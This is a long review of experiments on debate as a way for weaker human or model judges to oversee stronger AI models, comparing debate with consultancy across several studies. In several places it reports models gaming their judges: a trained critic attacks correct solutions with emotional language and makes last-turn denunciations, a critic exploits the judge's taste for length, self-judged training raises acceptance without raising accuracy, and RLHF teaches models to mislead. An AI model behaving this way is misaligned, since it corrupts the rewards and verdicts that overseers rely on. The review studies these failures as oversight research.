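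Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used questions about stories of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. They hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories. For each answer, right or wrong, a writer argued in its favor in up to 500 characters and chose up to three short extracts as support. The judges, 194 Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds with each story, far too little to read it. Judges rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the extracts, and the story with the extracts and the arguments.

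Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the extracts. Adding the arguments to the extracts did not help, so the two writers helped the judges only by pointing to relevant passages. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments, and judges who reported reading them were no more accurate than those who ignored them.

The writers had worked separately, so neither answered the other's points. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired ten more writers to attack the existing arguments, to see whether rebuttals would help. The researchers tried out 32 judges, kept the better half, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement, with the option to abstain.

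When the scoring rewarded abstention mildly, judges who saw the story and the extracts were right 74.8% of the time. Judges who also saw the arguments were right 72.8% of the time, and 72.2% of the time after reading the counter-arguments. When the reward for abstention was larger, judges were right 66.7% of the time without arguments and 64.7% of the time with both arguments and counter-arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with 16 judges the experiment could have missed a small benefit from debate.

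Raters who checked a sample of the arguments gave them more than seven out of ten on average, so poor writing is not an obvious explanation. But the judges could not question the writers, and could look for the answer themselves.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Michael and colleagues used the same collection of questions but hid the story from the judges, who saw only the passages that debaters quoted. The software marked each quotation as genuine. Judges could question the debaters and decided when to stop. Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team, served as both debaters and judges.

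In an experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = .04). With samples this size, debate's true advantage could be anywhere from about zero to 21 percentage points. The comparison was also not fully controlled, because debates began in February 2023, consultancies were only added in June, and the set of debaters changed over those months. Michael and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would have been right only about 92.5% of the time, because some questions were flawed or ambiguous.

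Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with four, and revealed less of the story (3.5% compared with 5.8%). Michael and colleagues suggest this is because judges can give some credit to a claim the opponent fails to refute, whereas a lone consultant has to back up everything with quotations.

A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The consultancy average was worse than the −1 a judge would have scored by answering 50-50 at the start and stopping. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

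Michael and colleagues also examined the roughly 24 debates in which the judge was wrong. In 46% of them the honest debater had not made good use of important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply. The researchers expect more skilled debaters and better-trained judges to make fewer such mistakes. But more skilled debaters would also be better at lying, and a sample this small can't show which effect would be larger.

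When GPT-4 argued in place of people, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer but 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to recognise.

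Michael and colleagues conclude that more skilled experts make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Their results fit this conclusion, but the difference between human debates and GPT-4 debates was not statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes another project, in which people who could not program judged answers to coding questions. The researchers dropped it after two pilots, chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue for wrong answers to easy questions competently enough for a fair test.

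### Judges who already have an opinion

People already have opinions about many questions that matter, unlike the plot of a story they haven't read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. They answered before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite. Both formats lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

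Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancy sessions. Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that gap arose because consultancy made them less accurate. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 points in debates and fell by 7.5 in consultancies. Sceptics improved in both formats, and debate's 4.7-point lead among them was not statistically significant. In the published version, Rahman and colleagues report that debate had an advantage over consultancy of 4 to 10 points across claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

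Consultancy did the most harm when the consultant was wrong and the judge had started out right. Only 49.3% of these judges kept the right answer. Judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, though still not very accurate. Their Brier score, which measures the squared error of stated probabilities, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%.

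Rahman and colleagues also had models judge the debates. GPT-4o-style judges without a persona reached 69.8% accuracy, about the same as people, while models told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

### Starting half the judges from a false belief

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. A person's choice between the two statements depends on a more general belief. In one pair, the first statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second is that it paid for research into them and gave up. People who think nobody has ever built a working supersonic aircraft will tend to choose the second, which is false.

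Participants first said which general belief they held. Carro and colleagues kept the numbers of participants with true and false beliefs roughly equal, removing some responses at random where necessary. Enough people already held false beliefs that the study did not have to induce them. Each participant then chose between two specific statements. In the main condition, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and chose again. The five human experiments retained 507 of about 690 participants.

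If most judges knew the answers beforehand, they could score well after a debate that taught them nothing. Starting with an even split between right and wrong answers leaves enough errors for debate to correct and enough right answers for it to undermine, so the experimenters can measure both effects. The even split also explains why only 41.3% of the 92 judges in the main condition were right at first, which is worse than guessing. The 45 who held a false general belief were right 20% of the time.

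After the debate, 57.6% of judges were right (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). Nineteen had switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four had switched the other way. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among judges with a false general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among the rest, but neither rise was significant on its own.

The p-value indicates that such a lopsided set of switches would be unlikely if debate had no effect, but it doesn't measure how many judges ended up right. Of the 92 judges, 39 were wrong at the end, including 35 who had started wrong and kept their answer. If these verdicts had been used as training rewards, the liar would have won 42% of the games. People tossing coins would get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time, so the experiment is stronger evidence that debate improved on a bad start than that the judges ended up better than chance.

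The gain also depends on the mix of judges. If nine in ten judges had started with a true general belief, and each group's accuracy had changed as it did here, overall accuracy would have risen by about 10 points instead of 16.

One of the debates suggests why so many judges did not change their views. The honest debater said that Concorde, a supersonic passenger jet, entered commercial service in 1976. The opponent replied that the government could not have banned something that did not functionally exist. Carro and colleagues asked participants not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde saw two confident claims and had no way to check either.

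In the consultancy condition, the accuracy of the 80 judges fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Final accuracy differed by nine points between the debate and consultancy groups, which could be chance in samples this small. The groups differed more clearly in how much their accuracy changed, but the consultancy group started ten points higher, partly because 48 of its 80 members held a true general belief.

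Another 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, with a confidence interval from 49% to 67%. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections carry over to related questions, but the interval includes chance.

### Juries and model judges

To test voting, Carro and colleagues later sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the best result for human judges. Both gains were significant (p = .028), but because they compare groups before and after a debate, they don't show how much voting adds. Of the individual judges pooled from the debate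 and deliberation experiments, 61.3% were right after the debate, so voting may have added only a few points.

Judges' confidence somewhat predicted their accuracy. In that pool, 75% of the judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right, but only 27.6% of judges were that confident. Discussing a debate in small groups for three to ten minutes did not improve people's accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

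Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to weaker models. These were the percentages of correct answers when the experimenters had not instructed the model to hold any belief:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

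Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite significant (p = .068), and its accuracy fell slightly more after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Most of these models began with far fewer mistakes to correct than the human judges, and even after its fall Sonnet was right more often than they were. This qualifies the contrast in the paper's title between people, who correct their judgements through debate, and weaker models, which do not.

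To bring the models closer to the human starting point, Carro and colleagues told half of them to hold the false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Sonnet barely changed. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt included instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it for good enough reasons. A model that keeps the false belief may be following the first instruction.

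Discussion sometimes made panels of model judges less accurate, as it can with human committees. When three copies of Sonnet had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during discussion. When they were allowed to disagree, a copy that alone held the right view gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a copy that alone held the wrong view. Mixed panels of seven improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, but their members differed in both underlying model and assigned persona, so the results don't show which difference helped. Enlarging panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

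### Why the studies disagree

The results look less contradictory with each study's two baselines side by side. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts:

| Study | Judge without arguments | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns, mild reward for abstaining | 74.8 | 72.2 | not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50 | 84 | 74 |
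| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | about 50 | 78 | 80 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2 | 70.1 | 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | 41.3 | 57.6 | 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 85.3 | 79.0 | 76.6 |

Whether judges could see the text probably accounts for most of the difference between the first two studies. Judges who can't see the story can learn about it only from the debaters. In the human sessions at New York University, a single consultant, honest only half the time, raised judges' accuracy from about 50% to 74%, and adding an opponent raised it another ten points. So about 70% of the gain came from hearing an informed person who could quote the story. Parrish and colleagues' judges already had the story and the best extracts before they read any arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which also hid the text,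 found a large benefit for human judges.

Carro and colleagues hid nothing from their human judges, who still improved, so hidden text can't be the whole explanation. But those judges lacked the relevant facts, which were probably in the models' training data. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and least when it has to change a judge's mind. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found no benefit on coding and logic tasks when the critic had no advantage over the judge.

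Consultancy is an easier baseline to beat than the judge alone, particularly when the consultant lies well. In every row of the table where debate wins, judges are less accurate with consultancy than with debate, but consultancy clearly improves on the judge alone only in Michael and colleagues' study. Debate's lead over consultancy can therefore grow without any improvement in debate, because lying consultants get better at fooling judges who hear no opposing argument.

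Debate length explains less of the difference between these results than one might expect. Parrish and colleagues attributed their first result to the lack of rebuttals, but adding a round of rebuttals changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Carro and colleagues found a gain even though each side had only 300 words and judges asked no questions. Longer debates may help when judges can question the debaters about weak points, as they could in the New York experiment, but none of these studies tested this separately.

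Debater skill probably matters, since GPT-4's debates were visibly worse than the students' and gave no advantage over consultancy. Debates between later models did beat consultancy with human judges, though on different questions. Most of these debaters could write freely within limits on length and quotation, but Carro and colleagues also required each debater to argue consistently from the general belief behind its statement. OpenAI's team had abandoned free-form debate in 2019 because dishonest debaters won by being evasive. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study the format further in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

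Accuracy also varied between judges. OpenAI's team had wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. None of these studies reached that on average, but the better half of Michael and colleagues' judges were each right in at least 90% of the human debates. This fits Irving and Askell's threshold idea for strong judges, but doesn't show whether debate harms weak ones.

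## Experiments in which weaker models judge debates

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a weaker model as the judge. Rahman and colleagues collected 896 sessions with people, whereas Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made about five million model calls for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024).

The debaters in these experiments were not trained to debate, so the results can show whether a transcript helps a particular judge, but not what debaters would learn if their reward depended on the verdict. Developers had also trained the models in the 2024 study to be honest, which may make them poor at lying. Google DeepMind trained debaters in 2026, and in preliminary runs reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a critic learned to win by writing at great length because the judge favoured long critiques. A critic that had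 not been rewarded for winning would probably not have learned to exploit this preference.

### Nine tasks in 2024

In the 2024 study, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments. The study used nine sets of two-answer questions and sampled 128 questions from each. Three sets came with a text that the judge could not see, as in the debates about stories. Five had no hidden material and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, logic, school mathematics and graduate-level science. The last set used images that the judge could see.

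Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate did less well:

| Judge | Text hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No gain | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = .037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = .1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

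Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so its results provide little evidence about weak supervisors. The weaker judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, benefited little or not at all from debate when they had all the information. On tasks where a text was hidden from the judge, every judge did best when it was allowed to read the text.

Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make it less accurate, perhaps because it relied on its own reasoning and ignored the debaters' arguments. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges would improve with training, since developers train models to answer questions but seldom to judge debates.

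They also rated debaters by how often they persuaded the judge. Judges reached slightly more accurate verdicts with more persuasive debaters, mainly when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. This weakly supports the prediction that better debaters make verdicts more accurate, but most of the comparisons were between different models, and none of the models had been trained to win debates.

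### When the adviser chooses its answer

A deployed assistant normally gives the answer it thinks is right. To imitate this, Kenton and colleagues selected the consultancies where the assigned answer matched the one the consultant would have given, and called this open consultancy. In open debate, one debater defends its preferred answer and the other has to oppose it.

The model's preferred answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. Judges in open consultancy usually accepted this answer, whether it was right or wrong. Open debate made them much better at noticing wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. On questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate.

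A judge who believed everything would have been right on 88% of those questions without supervising anything. For this reason, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues against using judge accuracy as a measure. It proposes measuring how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. A judge who believes everything rewards both equally, so the difference is zero.

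### Five pairs of models in 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a May 2026 preprint by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, tests debate with no information hidden from the judge. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution with no critic.

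The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A solution counted as correct if it passed the test programs or, for the puzzles, matched the target grid exactly.

Most solutions were correct, so a judge could get respectable accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for correct solutions and the F1 score for incorrect ones. The F1 score for incorrect solutions is high only if the judge rejects most of them and most of the solutions it rejects are incorrect.

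Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 70%. Its F1 score is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.41. A judge that approves 65 of the correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 incorrect ones has an accuracy of 85% and a macro-F1 of 0.81. The second judge's accuracy is 15 percentage points higher than the first's, while its macro-F1 is 0.40 higher.

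The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100. It includes mathematics results that Elasky and colleagues added in June 2026, using olympiad-style problems.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
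| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

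On code and logic, three pairs gained 14 to 16 points over consultancy, and their accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points. The other two pairs showed no significant change, though the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

The three pairs also did 15 to 19 points better than when the judge saw only the solution, a clearer success than any the 2024 study found on tasks without a hidden text. Debate improved on consultancy mainly because judges approved fewer incorrect solutions. With the larger Qwen models, these mistakes fell from 16.0% of all verdicts to 8.7%. They matter for training because each one rewards a model for a wrong answer.

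In mathematics, all three pairs scored higher with debate than with consultancy, but this comparison overstates the benefit of debate because judges did worse with consultancy than when they saw only the solution. Compared with showing judges only the solution, full debate raised scores by about five points for the larger Qwen models, barely changed them for gpt-oss and lowered them by five points for the smaller Qwen models.

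The preprint had excluded mathematics because a bad argument can still lead to a correct final number. In one pilot debate, the critic accepted an unproved claim that the whole solution depended on, and the final answer happened to be right.

### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks what the critic says.

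In the three successful pairs on code and logic, the critic was clearly a better classifier than its judge. In the other two pairs, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was better by less than one point. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that ability alone was not enough for success.

To see whether judges checked the arguments themselves, Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the successful pairs, judges did their own checking in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smallest Qwen judge did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates. No person checked a sample of Claude Opus's labels.

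In one programming debate, the task was to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted some impossible totals. When the larger Qwen judge saw only the solution, it worked through the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the error, the judge made up its own test, a tree with three nodes and a total of three. The smallest possible total for three nodes is five, so the judge rejected the program.

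In the other debate, the program printed 4 for an input of zero instead of the correct answer, 1. The critic identified this input but misstated what the program would print. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The two conditions are a plausible explanation, but on code and logic either both held or both failed in all five pairs, so the results can't show whether both are needed. It is also unclear how much the successful judges actually checked. When they saw a critique, their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop probably reflects harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often just approve the critic's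 verdict, in which case a supervisor would need a critic it could already trust.

The gain from debate also depends on how badly the judge does without a critic. For the larger Qwen models on code, a simpler judge prompt cut debate's lead over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3. A judge as large as the debaters cut it to 3.3 with the original prompt and 1.9 with the simpler one, and the 1.9-point lead was no longer significant. Scores after debate hardly changed, because the critic brought each judge up to about the same level.

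Most of the benefit came from a single critique. In the three successful pairs, judges who read only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For the Opus models, using only the opening statement cut the cost from $1.55 to $0.76 per puzzle. On code, adding a second consultant instead of a critic made no significant difference to the larger Qwen judge's score and lowered the smallest Qwen judge's score by 5.6 points.

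Rebuttals may have added little because these critics had no incentive to mislead. They could agree with the proposer, and no model had to defend an answer it would otherwise reject. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of peer review than to a test of the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. If training taught critics to invent faults, a proposer's reply might matter much more.

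Very small models have judged debates poorly in several studies, including Gemma 7B in 2024 and Gemma-3-4B in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. This fits Irving and Askell's threshold idea, although Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable judge, also seemed to lose accuracy in the second experiment.

All these results depend on the answer key being correct. In earlier debates about BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of the solutions that the tests marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues blame the tests, and their audit flagged problems in 646 of 1,140 tasks. One task was to generate a series of dates that included both ends of the range. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine, so a judge who approved a correct program would have been marked wrong.

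### Letting the experts change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, share the early critics' worry that debate rewards persuasion over truth. They tell two models that disagree to look for the truth together. In each turn, the models identify the premise or step they disagree about (the crux), and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The models stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the transcript and answers the question.

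Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. One pair was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the other GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In the debate condition, both models had to defend their original answers. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
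|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better consultant's original answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points, but debate was a weak baseline. Choosing at random between the two models' answers would have been right half the time. Always taking the stronger model's original answer would have beaten disagreement resolution overall, although a supervisor would need to know which model in each pair was stronger. With GPT-4o and Claude, even two consultants that did not interact gave better results.

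The models came to agree on at least 96% of questions, and the GPT-4o-mini judge then adopted their answer 605 times out of 607. So the method's accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the models agree on the right answer. GPT-4o changed its answer on 86% of its turns, and about two in five of those changes were from the right answer to the wrong one.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason honestly, and say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable if the models don't. This comparison seems too generous to their method. If both models settled on the same wrong answer, the judge in their method would almost certainly accept it, while zero-sum debate at least rewards one of them for objecting.

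## What happens when debaters are optimised to win

Early critics of debate worried that training models to win would reward persuasion over truth. Since 2023 researchers have tested this by training debaters to win, or by using best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N arguments and the experimenters keep the one a judge scores highest.

Optimising the debaters can change how often the judge's verdict is right, how often the proposed answer is right, and how honestly each debater argues. These don't have to change together. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions to maths problems are correct, and a critic has learned to make the judge doubt nearly everything. The judge accepts 24 of the 80 correct solutions (30%) and 2 of the 20 wrong ones (10%), so its verdict is right only 42 times in 100. But training still pushes the model towards correct solutions, because the judge accepts them more often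 than wrong ones. If developers deploy only the model's first answer, they might tolerate a bad judge and a dishonest critic if the answers improve.

### Debaters who have to defend an assigned answer

In a 2023 progress update from Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt to train debaters. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a story, without seeing the other's argument. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, could not see the story. The more strongly it favoured one side, the more that side gained and the other lost.

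Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, but the judge was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters. Its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% on 500 new questions when the team trained it on correct answers alongside the debaters. A judge that had the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Radhakrishnan suspected the models were still too weak for debater strength to matter.

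*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports a clearer effect without training the debaters. The researchers built 20 debaters from four language models. Some picked the most convincing of several draft arguments, and some revised a draft after another model criticised it. In a tournament, debaters won more often when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters.

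With the most persuasive debaters and consultants, these were the percentages of correct verdicts:

| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

Making consultants more persuasive, by contrast, lowered the judge's accuracy. The researchers suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at arguing for right answers, so selecting the most convincing arguments mostly helped them argue for wrong ones.

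These results favour debate's inventors over the critics, but a debater's persuasiveness depended mainly on which language model it used. A better model may also understand the story better, which could help the judge whether or not the model is trying to win. The debaters also had to support their claims with quotations that software checked against the story. The researchers point out that without that check, a liar could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell.

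Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a single model, Llama 3 8B, to avoid comparing different models. The model wrote two versions of each speech about a hidden story. The researchers played both versions through to the end of the debate, then trained the model to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in its side. They used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and had fine-tuned it on people's verdicts, partly because it agreed with consultants 72% of the time before fine-tuning.

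Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate (p < 10⁻⁶). Similar training made consultants more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debaters quoted about twice as much of the story, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. Arnesen and colleagues also tested both on GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. The correlation between win rates with GPT-4o and with the training judge was 0.98 for debaters and only 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the debaters had learned something more general than the consultants, who had learned what worked on one particular judge.

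Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. The judge was right in 77% of debates, and 75% of the time when it read speeches from two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. It was as accurate in one-turn debates, which left no room for rebuttal, as in two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues think an opponent's speech may make unsupported claims look weak by comparison. If so, training against an opponent discourages such claims even when neither debater exposes a lie.

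The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was far more capable than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it could not see the story. The experiment therefore did not test whether debate works when the judge is less capable than the debaters. The experimenters also assigned the answers, so they could not test whether debate training leads a model to propose better ones.

### Approval training without an opponent

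Kenton and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that RLHF, which trains models to win human approval, can encourage answers that are convincing but factually wrong.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that training against a model judge can raise the share of answers the judge accepts without making more of them right. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and trained on its own verdicts. The answer format left the model little room to reason, so only 21% of its answers were right at the start. Training raised the share it accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that was right stayed at about 20%.

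The wrong answers also fooled other judges. Zhou formed a panel of models from three families that accepted an answer only if all the models agreed. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Rewarding the model for correct answers instead did not inflate the judge's scores, so the problem came from the judge, not the training method.

When the model could reason step by step, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy reached only about 9 percentage points, compared with 74 in the main experiment. The model already got about 84% of the problems right before training, so there were few wrong answers for the judge to accept.

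Zhou found that the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and 72% when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer. But this remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem itself.

### Choosing from thousands of arguments

In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N to test whether a critic would prevent judge hacking. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That came to about 52,500 texts per problem and cost around $500. Weaker models then judged how likely each solution was to be right.

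The researchers could imitate training either side by selecting more or less strictly from this collection of solutions and critiques. For example, they could imitate a strong critic by scoring each solution after the most damaging of ten critiques, and a strong proposer by then keeping the highest-scoring of ten solutions. The main test covered 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, each of which Sonnet solved only some of the time.

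Without a critic, selecting the programs the judge scored highest made the selected programs less likely to work, but the same method raised accuracy on the visual puzzles by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic countered judge hacking on programs and proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. On programs and puzzles, debate also did better than a proposer given as much extra thinking as the longest debates used.

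Choosing more damaging critiques did not significantly change the proposer's accuracy. According to a follow-up analysis, sampling many critiques helped mostly because averaging the judge's scores over them cancelled out noise. Picking the harshest critique added little except on programs with rebuttals.

In one programming problem, the task was to compute how many random moves a walker needs, on average, to visit every point on a tree with N arms of length M. Sonnet's program used a guessed formula that fitted the one sample answer. A weak critique went through several small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula fitted them, which left the judge leaning towards accepting the program. A stronger critique used the case of two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and claimed that the right answer was 4. The judge then gave the program no chance of being correct.

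The right answer is 5. The walker reaches one end in one move. Each attempt to reach the other end takes two moves and has an even chance of success, so reaching it takes four more moves on average. The stronger critique was right that the formula failed, but its arithmetic was wrong. The judge, which had to answer in one word, did not catch the mistake. A critic may therefore lead the judge to the right verdict without the judge understanding why it is right.

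Best-of-N can only pick arguments that a model already produces occasionally, and it carries nothing over from one problem to the next. Training can make a model use a rare trick routinely, so that it works on the same judge thousands of times. Arcadia Alignment therefore considers success with best-of-N necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training.

### A critic that attacked correct solutions

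Another team trained both debaters in 2026, using copies of Qwen3-30B. One copy proposed solutions to competition maths problems, the other criticised them, and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each solution was right. In a longer version, the proposer replied to the criticism and the critic then gave a final response.

Training with a critic improved the proposer's accuracy more than training without one, but less than training on the correct answers. When Qwen3-30B also served as the judge, the methods gave similar results, probably because it could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

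Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh, emotional language whether or not they were correct. In the longer version, it would agree with the proposer and then denounce the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After the first 50 steps of training, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The proposer's answers still kept improving, which can happen as long as correct solutions win more often than wrong ones.

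The team published one run of each method and put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts, so the comparison between debate and the baseline is weak evidence. Kenton and colleagues add that Qwen could already solve most of these problems, and they think the team restricted Qwen's reasoning to leave room for improvement.
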